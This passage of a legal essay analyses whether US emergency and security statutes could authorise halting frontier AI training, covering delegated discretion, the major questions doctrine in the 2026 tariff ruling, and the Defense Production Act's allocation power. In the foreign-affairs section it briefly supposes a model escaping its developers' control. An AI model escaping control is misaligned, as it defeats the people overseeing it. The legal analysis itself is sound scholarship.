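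Elrod also limited the power to define. A defining characteristic would "raise serious questions" if it had no rational connection to the statute, or if its scope differed so much from the original term's that it effectively replaced the term. An agency may use a proxy, but not one that often gives a different answer from the test Congress chose. Suppose Congress let the Secretary of Commerce define and suspend "hazardous" AI training, and the Secretary defined it by the amount of computing power used. Under Elrod's test, the definition would probably stand if large training runs were usually the dangerous ones. If it mostly covered harmless runs, or missed the dangerous ones, the Secretary would have replaced Congress's test with another.

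Elrod first had to decide whether the major questions doctrine applied. She thought great political significance, a large economic effect and an intrusion on state law could each trigger it. The salary rule would cost and transfer about $472 million in its first year and affect 1.2 million workers, but recent major questions cases had involved hundreds of billions of dollars. Mayfield asked the court to consider the most sweeping rule the claimed power would allow. Elrod declined because the Supreme Court had looked at the rule actually issued in recent cases.

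That holding would help a government that used a broad power modestly. A court would judge an order that stopped one training run by the cost of that order alone, even if the same words could in theory support an industry-wide halt. But the point is open to dispute, because in the eviction case the Supreme Court asked whether the CDC's reading would also let it order free grocery deliveries. Mayfield wanted Elrod to ask the same kind of question.

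### An express grant that was not enough

An agency can lose even when it has an express power to define a term, as the Supreme Court showed in *Rutherford v. United States* (May 2026). The case concerned the US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch that issues guidelines for federal judges. A judge may shorten a prisoner's sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons." Congress did not define the phrase, but it told the Commission to "describe what should be considered" such reasons and to give criteria and examples. The only express limit was that a prisoner's rehabilitation is not enough by itself.

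Daniel Rutherford committed two armed robberies in 2003 and received more than 42 years in prison, 32 of them under mandatory minimums for using a gun. In 2018, Congress reduced those minimums, which would have cut his 32 years to 14, but it did not extend the change to people already sentenced. In 2023, the Commission decided that a judge could consider such a change in the law if the prisoner had an unusually long sentence, had served at least ten years of it, and faced a gross disparity between that sentence and the one he would likely receive today. Rutherford asked for a shorter sentence on that basis.

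The Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Barrett accepted that Congress had empowered the Commission to "give meaning" to the phrase, which is how Roberts had described express delegations in Loper Bright. But she wrote that the Commission's interpretation must fall "within the statutory goalposts, no matter how wide they might be," and she concluded that it did not. She reasoned that the disparity was not extraordinary, because new sentencing laws usually apply only to future cases, and that it was not a compelling reason to shorten a sentence, because Congress had created it deliberately. She did not define the exact limits of the Commission's discretion, because she needed only to show that this policy was outside them.

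Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority should have asked only whether the Commission had acted reasonably, because all three of Roberts's categories appeared in the statute. The Commission had express power to describe the reasons, it was filling up details, and Congress had asked it for guidance on the "appropriate use" of sentence reductions. She added that whether a reason is extraordinary is "a question of degree, not of kind."

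Sotomayor's account of the delegation is convincing, and Barrett hardly disputed it. They disagreed about what counts as a boundary. Barrett treated Congress's decision not to help people already sentenced as a limit on the Commission, while Sotomayor thought Congress had denied them automatic relief without forbidding a judge to consider the change in an individual case. In *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court's Opinion in Rutherford* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026), Michael Pepson calls the decision the first of that term to meaningfully discuss delegated discretion, and he sides with Barrett on the court's duty to set outer limits.

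Opponents of an AI halt could use the ruling by framing each objection as a question about the boundary of the agency's discretion, which the court decides for itself, and by looking for other laws that mark that boundary. Suppose Congress had required safety tests before a company could release a frontier model, but had considered and left out a power to stop training. The companies would argue, as Barrett did, that the government could not use a vague phrase in another statute to undo that choice. Since the phrase in Rutherford came with an express power to define it, "necessary" or "appropriate" without such a power is unlikely to give an agency more protection.

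The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington has since ruled similarly in *Hospital Menonita de Guayama v. NLRB*, holding that judges have an independent duty to determine the scope of the National Labor Relations Board's authority. The foundation expects the decision to make it harder for agencies to present old forms of deference as authority delegated by particular statutes.

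None of these rulings relied on "necessary" or "appropriate" alone, and neither did Smith's second herring decision. The evidence for discretion so far is much stronger when a statute expressly empowers an agency to define a term than when it contains only a flexible term.

### Justice Gorsuch's worry

The Sentencing Commission's work came before the Supreme Court again on October 13, 2026, in *Beaird v. United States*. The guidelines recommend a longer sentence for some people who illegally possess a gun that can take a "large capacity magazine." In its published commentary, the Commission explains that the phrase covers a magazine holding more than 15 rounds. Kendrick Beaird, whose earlier felony convictions barred him from having a gun, had one with a 17-round magazine. He argued that this was an ordinary size and that the lower court should not have deferred to the commentary.

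The question presented to the Supreme Court in *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025) is whether *Stinson v. United States* (1993) still states the right rule for deference to the commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines. *Stinson* required courts to follow the commentary unless it was inconsistent with the guideline, as *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) explains. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether that rule survived *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). The Justice Department reads *Kisor* to allow deference only when a regulation is "genuinely ambiguous," according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference* (2026). Because the department did not defend the ruling against Beaird, the Court appointed an outside lawyer to argue for *Stinson*.

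Justice Gorsuch worried that a ruling for the Sentencing Commission's commentary would leave "a pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*. Federal law requires judges to consider the Commission's guidelines. He asked why, if that duty lets the Commission issue binding interpretations, other agencies would not point to similar language in their own statutes. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026) quotes him as saying, "What would be left of *Loper Bright*?" Balls & Strikes is an opinion site hostile to the Court's conservative majority.

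His colleagues seemed less concerned. Roberts distinguished Loper Bright as a case about executive agencies interpreting statutes, whereas the Commission is part of the judicial branch and its advice does not bind judges. Justice Alito asked Beaird's lawyer how a court could decide what counts as "large" without some deference to "what is essentially a policy call." Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reported that some justices wondered whether a ruling for Beaird would lead thousands of prisoners to seek new sentences. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

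The decision's effect on other agencies will depend more on the Court's reasoning than on the result. If the Court keeps Stinson for the reason Roberts gave, that effect will be small. Alito's remark could have a wider effect, because "large" is a matter of degree, like "distinct" in Kagan's squirrel example. If a majority called the choice of 15 rounds a policy decision, that would lend some support to Goodson's view that certain words have no exact meaning for a court to find. Even then, the case would not settle when Congress has left such a choice to an agency, because the Commission wrote both the guideline and the commentary.

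### Ordinary readers

Judges on all sides of these cases claim to know what Congress's words convey. Marko Petrovic, Kevin Tobia and Daniel Walters ran a series of experiments with more than 5,000 American readers who were not legal specialists, testing whether each of Roberts's three kinds of language communicates discretion to them. Legal Theory Blog describes their paper in *Petrovic, Tobia, and Walters on Statutory Delegations of Discretion* (2026). The paper's abstract explains this design but gives no results for any of the three kinds.

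Laypeople's answers matter because most of the current justices favor textualism, which interprets a statute by what its words would mean to an ordinary, reasonably informed reader, not by what members of Congress privately intended. For a textualist, whether a statute delegates discretion therefore depends on whether such a reader would understand it to leave the agency a choice. Barrett argued this way in *Biden v. Nebraska* with her story about the babysitter and the credit card, though she relied on her own sense of how a reader would react.

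Such experiments could test several of the rival theories. If readers saw as much discretion in "appropriate" as in "appropriate, in the judgment of the Secretary," that would count against Thapar's test, which requires a reference to the agency's judgment. If they saw discretion only in an express power to define terms, Vermeule's idea of implied delegation would lose much of its support among textualists.

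However, a judge could reasonably hesitate to rely on a survey. Textualists generally look for the meaning that words had when Congress enacted them, and survey respondents in the 2020s may not read a statute from 1950 as people did then. The "reasonably informed" reader of legal theory also knows more about the rest of the statute than most respondents would. And grants of power to agencies are addressed mainly to officials and lawyers, so some judges may prefer to ask how those readers understand them.

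A survey about discretion in general would also not answer the hardest question about an AI halt. People may well agree that an official who can take "necessary" measures has some choice, but doubt that the choice includes shutting down an industry's central work. To learn more, researchers would have to show readers the full emergency statute, describe the halt, and ask whether the words cover it.

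### Old grants and new problems

The Congress that wrote an old emergency statute could not have had AI training in mind, whatever today's readers think. Christopher Walker discusses this problem in a new essay, *Delegation and Independent Judgment*. In 2020, he and Jonathan Adler argued that presidents and agencies use broad grants in old statutes to deal with new problems, in ways that the enacting Congress would not have expected and the present Congress would not approve. They wanted Congress to renew agencies' statutes regularly, so that it would have to reconsider the powers in them.

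In *Revisiting Delegation and Time*, an August 2026 post that introduces the essay, Walker argues that the courts have since created another problem, because a judge who reads an old statute independently may get it wrong or reach a result that the current Congress does not want. He thinks the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron both make it harder for Congress to legislate. He expects people who fear presidential overreach and people who fear judicial overreach to find the same reason to support regular renewal.

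The essay is in slight tension with his brief for the Chamber of Commerce in *Relentless*, which urged the court to use its own judgment and read the fishery law's catch-all clause narrowly. The two are compatible, since a court can be the right body to decide and still decide wrongly. But in the essay he acknowledges a risk that advocates of the narrow view of delegation tend to play down. If courts read an emergency statute too narrowly during a real emergency, Congress may not have time to correct them.

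An AI halt under a decades-old statute is nearly a textbook case of the problem Walker and Adler described. Congress's renewal of the statute could help either side. If a president had already used the statute against AI developers and Congress then renewed it without objection, the government could argue that Congress had accepted that use. Elrod noted in Mayfield that Congress had amended the Fair Labor Standards Act many times without disturbing the salary test, but added that this would persuade only judges who accept arguments from Congress's silence. If Congress renewed the statute before anyone had proposed using it to stop AI training, the renewal would prove very little. If Congress added a sentence allowing or forbidding such an order, neither side would need to argue about the meaning of "necessary."

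## Whether emergency and security statutes escape the major questions doctrine

In 2025, President Trump used a 1977 emergency statute to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. When businesses sued, the government argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes or to foreign affairs. If the U.S. Supreme Court had accepted either argument, the government could have defended an AI halt under a broadly worded security statute without pointing to clear authorization from Congress. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs, but no majority settled whether the doctrine has exceptions.

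### The tariffs and the votes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Once he declares a national emergency, he may investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit various dealings, including imports, in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

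Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and another over trade deficits. He set a duty of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods, and later a separate duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to law professor Ronald Levin's essay *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

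IEEPA does not mention tariffs. The government relied on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation," and argued that taxing imports is one way to regulate them. Roberts, writing for six justices, answered that many federal laws give officials power to regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that power included taxing. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits, such as a maximum rate or an expiry date. No earlier President had found a tariff power in IEEPA.

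That reasoning was enough to decide the case. Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined him there.

| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies to emergency statutes, and to tariffs even though they affect foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
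| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | IEEPA is clear enough to satisfy it, and it should not apply to foreign affairs anyway |

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) points out that only the parts of the Court's opinion that six justices joined are binding precedent. Those parts do not include the passages on exceptions to the major questions doctrine.

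### Emergencies

The government argued that Congress writes emergency statutes broadly so that officials can deal with dangers nobody foresaw. Roberts replied that the government had made nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the student loan case, and lost.

Six justices had rejected the emergency argument in *Nebraska*. They were the three who rejected it again in 2026, plus Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito. They said that the loan statute's emergency purpose could not stretch the words "waive or modify" to cover mass cancellation, and they then applied the doctrine to that statute. They did not explicitly say that the doctrine has no emergency exception, but a lower court that exempted emergency statutes today would have to explain why the loan statute was not exempt. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented in the tariff case, but they do not seem to have changed their minds about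 the emergency argument, since Roberts attributed it to the government alone.

If the government ordered an AI halt because of a purely domestic danger, it could not avoid the doctrine by pointing out that Congress wrote the statute for emergencies. *Nebraska* does not settle whether the doctrine applies when the danger is foreign, because the case concerned American borrowers during a pandemic and nobody claimed it involved foreign relations.

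Emergency statutes invite suspicion because Presidents can abuse them. Roberts quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in the 1952 steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA remain in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. The President declares the emergency himself, and the government argued that no court could review the declaration. Congress can end an emergency only by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Roberts inferred that a Congress worried about losing its powers would speak clearly if it meant to give them away without limit. Gorsuch added that a future President could use the same claimed power to tax gasoline cars in the name of climate change.

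This worry applies to an AI halt too. A President could call a company's models a threat because he disliked the company, and Congress could lift the order only with enough votes to override his veto. The worry is weaker if the statute expires unless Congress renews it, or if the President must wait for findings by other officials. Roberts objected to "unbounded delegations," and not every emergency statute contains one.

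Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse but rejects Gorsuch's remedy. The drawback of a strict reading is easy to overlook in a tariff case, because a country can wait some months for Congress to vote on import duties. It may not be able to wait that long if a training run is about to produce something dangerous. A halt ordered on those grounds would also be easier to abuse, since few people outside the company and the government could check the claim of danger.

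### Foreign affairs and national security

Kavanaugh had set out his view a year earlier in a concurrence in *Consumers' Research*, the telephone subsidy case. He wrote that in these fields Congress often means to "give the President substantial authority and flexibility," and that the President also has some constitutional powers of his own there. If the major questions doctrine is a way to determine what Congress meant, it makes little sense to presume that Congress was reluctant to delegate where it usually delegates freely. Del Terzo (2026) takes the point seriously in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, noting that Congress knows how to write narrow foreign affairs laws when it wants them.

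Roberts's opinion does not fully answer whether emergency and security statutes escape the major questions doctrine. He accepted that Congress may well intend to give Presidents flexibility in many security matters, but he thought it made no sense to presume this for tariffs. Tariffs obviously affect other countries, but the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. He left other powers aside with the phrase "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs." The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Should The Non-Delegation Doctrine and the Major Question Doctrine Apply* (2026) likewise finds that Kavanaugh and Thomas raised important issues that Roberts and Gorsuch did not fully address.

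According to Gorsuch, Kavanaugh would decide whether a case falls under his foreign affairs exception by asking whether the President's purpose in using the statute is to change the behavior of allies or enemies. If it is, the exception would apply even where the action has "significant domestic ramifications."

An AI halt could count as a foreign affairs matter or not, depending on its purpose. The President would plainly have a foreign affairs purpose if he stopped American training runs to persuade China to accept a matching halt, but not if he stopped them because a model in a California laboratory had escaped its developers' control. A halt to keep foreign spies from stealing a powerful model would be a less clear case. The government would have every reason to describe its order in foreign terms, and Gorsuch objected that almost any large program could qualify. He pointed out that the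 Court had applied the doctrine to climate change and COVID-19, though both were global threats. Kavanaugh voted with the majority in those cases, so he presumably does not think a danger becomes a foreign affairs matter just because it crosses borders.

Gorsuch proposed a narrower test, which depends on whether the President has his own constitutional power over the subject. The President commands the armed forces and negotiates treaties, for example, so a statute about troops may add to a power he already has, and the major questions doctrine might apply to it with less force. Gorsuch drew on a paper by Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith. *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine* rejects a general foreign affairs exception to the nondelegation doctrine but would apply that doctrine less strictly where a statute relates to independent presidential power. The tariffs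 failed Gorsuch's test because the government conceded that the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own.

According to Del Terzo, Kavanaugh called the test "jurisprudentially chaotic" because judges would first have to settle the limits of the President's own powers, which nobody has clearly defined. The criticism is fair, but Kavanaugh's alternative requires judges to separate foreign purposes from domestic ones, which is no easier when a President has both.

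The two justices also disagreed about older cases. The most relevant to an AI halt is *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), because the statute at issue used the words "necessary and appropriate." After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The Court held that he could detain enemy fighters, though the statute did not mention detention. Kavanaugh took this as evidence that broad security statutes can grant powers they do not mention. Gorsuch replied that armies have always detained enemy fighters and that the President commands the army.

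Gorsuch has the stronger argument in this exchange, and it weakens the legal case for a halt. Governments have no long tradition of stopping private research as part of war, and the President has no obvious power of his own to do it. Even in wartime, President Truman's role as commander in chief did not authorize him to seize the steel mills.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is slightly more helpful to the government. To free the American hostages in Iran, the government had agreed to suspend certain claims by US citizens against that country. The Court found that IEEPA did not authorize the suspension but upheld it anyway, partly because Presidents have some power of their own to settle such claims. If a halt were part of an agreement with another country, the government could cite this case. But suspending claims against a foreign state is very different from shutting down part of a domestic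 industry, and the Court warned repeatedly that it was deciding only the case before it.

Thomas voted to uphold the tariffs, but his separate dissent might count against a domestic halt. He thinks the only power the Constitution forbids Congress to delegate is its core legislative power, meaning the power to make rules under which people lose life, liberty or property. In his view, importing goods was a privilege at the founding, so Congress could delegate its power over import duties to the President. But he wrote that Congress cannot delegate its power to regulate commerce among the states, even in clear words. An order forbidding an American company to run its own computers looks much more like a loss of liberty or property than a customs duty does.

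### Counting votes for a halt

Six current justices accept the major questions doctrine in some form: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito. If a halt responded to a domestic danger, all six would probably require clear authorization. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett have said they would apply the doctrine to foreign affairs measures, and Roberts confined his reasoning on this point to tariffs. If a halt counted as a foreign affairs measure, there might therefore be no majority for requiring clear authorization.

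The government would still have to persuade five justices that the statute covers the order, and Kagan's opinion shows that even an ordinary reading of a statute can be demanding. She asked whether Congress had ever delegated such a power, whether it was likely to, and whether earlier Presidents had claimed it. Gorsuch said that this was in effect the major questions doctrine. Kagan denied that she had adopted the doctrine and said she was only reading the text in context, as she had in her earlier dissents. Whoever is right, her questions would be awkward for a government defending the first AI halt.

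Barrett and Gorsuch differ on how clearly Congress must delegate a major power. Barrett reads Gorsuch as requiring precise language for any such power. She thinks "less obvious" clues can be enough, as in the loan case.

Kavanaugh's reading of IEEPA shows what such clues might look like. In 1971, President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports, and the government later defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which contained the same words about regulating importation. An appeals court upheld the surcharge in 1975, and Congress used those words again in IEEPA two years later. Barrett was not persuaded, and the majority thought one ruling by a specialized court had not settled the words' meaning. A government defending a halt would have even less history to cite unless Congress had reenacted a statute after a President used it to stop some comparable activity.

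Levin argues in The Regulatory Review that the tariff ruling makes the doctrine look less important, because nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided the case differently without it, and because Barrett's support for it has become nominal. That may be true when the ordinary reading of a statute already goes against the government. But the tariff case could not show what the doctrine adds when the ordinary reading favors the government, as it might for a halt under a very broad statute. Harvard law professor Kristen Eichensehr concludes, in an essay presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026), that the justices left unsettled how, or even whether, the doctrine will apply in future foreign affairs cases.

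### What "deems necessary" adds

The ruling's brief discussion of *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) is the part that bears most directly on delegated discretion. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. President Ford used it to charge license fees on imported oil, and the Court upheld the fees in *Algonquin*. In the tariff case, the government argued that if the power to adjust imports can include charging money for them, the power to regulate imports can too.

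Roberts distinguished IEEPA from Section 232, which allows the President to "take such action" as he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. He wrote that IEEPA does not contain such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language." He also noted that the neighboring subsection of Section 232 mentions duties, which makes it natural to read the section as covering payments.

Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson, Gorsuch and Barrett joined this passage, so with its author it has six votes and is binding. It supports the broad view of delegation, because the six justices agreed that "deems necessary" gives a President discretion that a bare verb like "regulate" does not. This fits *Loper Bright*'s paragraph about flexible terms. It also fits Thapar's test, since the clause refers to the President's own judgment. A government lawyer defending a halt under a statute with those words would quote the passage.

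But Roberts was explaining why *Algonquin* did not control the tariff case. He did not hold that "deems necessary" is clear enough to authorize an action of vast significance, or say whether those words would have made the difference without the nearby reference to duties. He also refused to extend *Algonquin*, which the 1976 Court had described as limited. Section 232 also allows the President to act only after the Commerce Department has investigated a particular import and found a threat to national security.

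The statute behind the loan program also used the words "deems necessary", but there they covered only the use of two named powers, to waive and to modify, and the government lost. Section 232 lets the President take "such action" as he deems necessary to adjust imports, so he can also choose which action to take. An emergency statute worded like Section 232 would support an AI halt much better than one worded like the loan statute. Even that wording might not be enough, because the public health law in the eviction case ended with "other measures" that an official judged necessary, and the government still lost.

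Gorsuch's concurrence gives an older example of a court reading this kind of clause narrowly. In the 1850s, the charter of Cahaba, Alabama, let the town make whatever rules "shall appear to them requisite and necessary" for its security and welfare. The charter also mentioned licenses to sell liquor. The town set the price of a license at $1,000 and jailed a man who did not pay the fine for selling without one. An Alabama court ruled for him in 1857, reasoning that so high a fee amounted to a ban and that the charter did not expressly let the town ban liquor sales.

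A halt is also a ban, so the companies could cite this case in their favor. Gorsuch cited it as one of many signs that courts have long required clear authority for extraordinary delegated powers. He argued that Chevron deference obscured that rule for decades, and that the rule has returned now that Chevron is gone. Barrett answered that the old cases about towns and corporations show a background assumption that can inform how courts read a statute, but do not prove that the Supreme Court ever adopted a strict rule.

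### How much depended on taxation

Much of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (No. 24-1287) is about raising money, and that reasoning would not help an AI company challenge a halt, which would raise none. Chief Justice Roberts began the binding part of his opinion with the power to tax, which the framers gave to Congress. He then held that regulating is different from taxing. He added that if "regulate" included taxing, IEEPA would also let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

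Some of the reasoning in the tariff opinions might help the government defend an AI halt. IEEPA lets the President "prohibit" certain transactions, and the government argued that it must therefore allow tariffs, which are milder than a ban. Roberts replied that a tariff is "different in kind, not degree" from the listed powers. A halt avoids that problem because it is a prohibition. Kagan counted 99 combinations of IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing, and found that the 98 besides the one at issue all involve penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce. A halt is a restriction, so her objection to tariffs would not apply to it. The government would still have to show that training a model is one of the dealings IEEPA covers.

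Two of the majority's points do apply to an AI halt. The first is the lack of precedent. If no President in half a century has found a power in a statute, that is strong evidence that the statute does not grant it. The second is that Congress usually grants such a power expressly and with limits. This point will hurt the government's case more if Congress passes AI laws that let officials suspend training only under strict conditions, because a halt under a general emergency statute would then bypass those conditions, as Trump's tariffs bypassed the limits in the trade laws.

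The section on major questions depends less on taxation. Roberts wrote that the doctrine applies "with particular force" when the power of the purse is at stake, which implies that it can apply in other cases too. The Court had applied it to the employer vaccination rule, which involved no tax. Roberts also pointed out that the government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, more than nine times the cost of the loan program, and had said they helped to secure agreements that could be worth $15 trillion. A short AI halt might cost much less than the tariffs, but it could still count as a major question, since the Court had already applied the doctrine to an eviction ban worth about $50 billion.

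Gorsuch's test also applies beyond taxes. He relied on the fact that Congress holds the taxing power and the President has none of his own. The same is true of the power over interstate commerce, which Congress would most likely use to regulate AI training.

### Other security powers

Before the tariff ruling, scholars disagreed about how much the doctrine would hamper Presidents in security matters. *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, a 2023 article in the *Michigan Law Review*, warned that it threatened the legal basis of economic sanctions, because they generally depend on very broad delegations. Ezra (2025), in *Foreign Affairs Exceptionalism in Statutory Interpretation*, thought such fears were misguided. The ruling leaves sanctions fairly safe, because the majority treated blocking and prohibiting foreign transactions as the ordinary use of IEEPA. It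 offers less assurance that new uses of security statutes against American companies would survive a major questions challenge.

Del Terzo applies Gorsuch's test to several of these uses, two of which involve AI. In 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Del Terzo thinks these rules could survive more easily than the tariffs, partly because Congress had written a specific statute for export controls. The President also may have some power of his own over chips that serve military purposes, though he has none to stop a private company from selling civilian products abroad. Del Terzo is more doubtful about a 2023 order that used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese companies developing AI and other advanced technologies. The President has no independent power over where Americans invest, and nobody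 had used IEEPA that way before.

By the same reasoning, an AI halt would be in a weaker position than either, because it would govern what American companies do at home, with no sale or investment abroad to connect it to foreign commerce. Del Terzo adds that IEEPA may be unusual, since it gives the President a wide choice of remedies once he has declared an emergency. Statutes that require a finding about a specific import, product or transaction tie the action more closely to the finding.

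A 2026 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, instead draws the line by how Presidents use security statutes. Presidents used to invoke them to pressure foreign governments in a particular crisis. Carter froze Iranian assets to free the hostages, and the first President Bush embargoed Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. More recently, Presidents have used them to reshape the American economy. In 2018, Trump put tariffs on steel and aluminum under Section 232, although the Defense Department disagreed that the imports threatened its ability to meet national defense needs. Biden later blocked a Japanese company's purchase of U.S. Steel under the Defense Production Act after an inconclusive security review, reportedly siding with his political advisers over his national security adviser and his secretaries of state and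 defense.

The note argues that courts should apply the major questions doctrine to measures of the newer kind and should not defer to the President merely because he mentions security. The usual reasons for deference are that the executive has expertise, can keep secrets and can act fast. These reasons are weak when the aim is to build up steelmaking over many years.

An AI halt is hard to classify under this scheme. It would fall mainly on domestic companies, as the newer measures do, but the government could have better reasons for speed and secrecy than it had for the tariffs. If intelligence agencies learned that a foreign state was about to steal a dangerous model, officials might have to act within days and could not publish their evidence. Those reasons would largely disappear if the government wanted a long pause to let society adjust to AI. Courts that accepted the note's approach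 would therefore be more likely to defer on a short halt that responds to a specific foreign threat than on an open-ended halt.

The President has since reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and importers are challenging those too, according to The Regulatory Review. The new cases may show whether a statute with more specific wording and procedures is enough to authorize a very large program. The *Harvard* note reports that lower courts had mostly refused to question broad uses of Section 232 before the ruling.

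The government has also used a security power against an AI company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk to national security after it refused his demands about what Claude should be able to do. Federal agencies were to stop using its products permanently, and defense contractors were to do no business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Techdirt, a technology news and opinion site, reported that in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and permanently blocked these actions. The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic, denied it a fair process beforehand, and acted arbitrarily under the APA.

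Those grounds do not depend on how large a power the government claims. A company could raise them even against an order to stop a single training run, which would probably be too small to trigger the major questions doctrine. A President who won the argument about foreign affairs would still have to answer them.

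## Whether the words of the emergency statutes reach AI training

Before a court considered any constitutional claim, AI companies would argue that the statute behind a halt does not cover training. The government cannot defeat that argument by pointing to a flexible term in the statute, because such a term gives discretion only over what the surrounding nouns and verbs describe. For example, if a law lets a park warden close "such trails as he deems necessary for public safety," he may close one trail or all of them, but he may not close the parking lot, however dangerous it is.

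The government would most likely turn to one of four statutes. None of the provisions in the table mentions AI.

| Statute | Who decides, and when | What the official may do | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 101 | The President, as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Put some contracts ahead of others, and "allocate" | "Materials, services, and facilities" |
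| Communications Act, section 706 | The President, if he "deems it necessary" for security or defense and has proclaimed an emergency (for radio) or a war or threat of war (for wires) | Suspend or amend rules; close, use or control | Stations and facilities for radio or wire communication |
| IEEPA | The President, after he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | "Prevent or prohibit" use, transfers and other dealings | Property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest" |
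| Export Control Reform Act | The President, mainly through the Commerce Department, with no declared emergency | Set "appropriate controls," such as license requirements | Exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country |

### Allocating computing power

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President two powers. He may make companies give contracts that he deems necessary or appropriate for the national defense priority over all others. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities, choosing the manner, conditions and extent that he considers necessary or appropriate for the same purpose. This wording easily passes Judge Thapar's test because it refers to the President's own judgment. It also resembles the "deems necessary" clause that six justices in *Learning Resources* said confers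 discretion.

The purpose of the power is broad too. Congress has gradually widened the term "national defense" to include homeland security and domestic emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*. The government could argue that a halt to prevent an AI-assisted attack on the power grid serves the national defense, and a court would probably accept that. The harder dispute would be over whether the verbs describing what the government may do cover a halt.

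The priority power would be of limited use for halting AI training. The government could order computing time for its own work and require cloud companies to serve it first, so that a developer had to wait. But each order would displace private work only from the computing time the government bought. To stop all frontier training this way, the government would have to buy most of the country's advanced computing capacity and explain what it wanted that capacity for.

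The allocation power is the best basis in the four statutes for a domestic halt. A data center is a facility, computing time is a service and chips are materials. If the President may allocate them to whatever extent he deems appropriate, he could arguably allocate none of them to training runs above a certain size. The Commerce Department's regulations under section 101 already provide for similar measures. A "directive" can require a company to stop producing an item or using certain items, and an "allotment" caps how much of a material, service or facility may go to a particular use.

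The government could also cite a precedent from the Second World War, when an allocation power was used to close much of an industry. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to metals the war effort needed more. The wartime allocation law used nearly the same phrase about manner, conditions and extent as the Defense Production Act, which descends from the war powers laws of that period. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation.

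The gold mine order also shows the weakness of the argument. Allocating something means dividing it among uses. The Board closed the gold mines because it wanted their workers and machines used elsewhere, whereas an AI halt would leave the chips idle. The Commerce regulations allow allocation only when supply is too short to meet defense needs through priority orders, or when such orders would severely disrupt the economy. Section 101 bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace unless he finds it scarce and essential to the national defense. A government that halted training because the model might be dangerous would not be responding to a shortage.

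Recent practice also favors the companies. CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists uses of the Act for the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and domestic minerals. In each case, the government mainly wanted to increase supply. In 1953, Congress let four of the Act's seven titles expire, including harsher powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. A judge could take that as a sign that Congress had not left the President a power to shut down an industry.

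A narrower order would have much better prospects. Suppose a new model had exposed flaws in software that hospitals and utilities use, and the government needed huge computing power to find and repair them within weeks. It could direct several data centers to do that work first. Some training runs would pause as a side effect, but the order would allocate a scarce service to a defense need, as the statute describes. The order would have to end when the repairs were finished.

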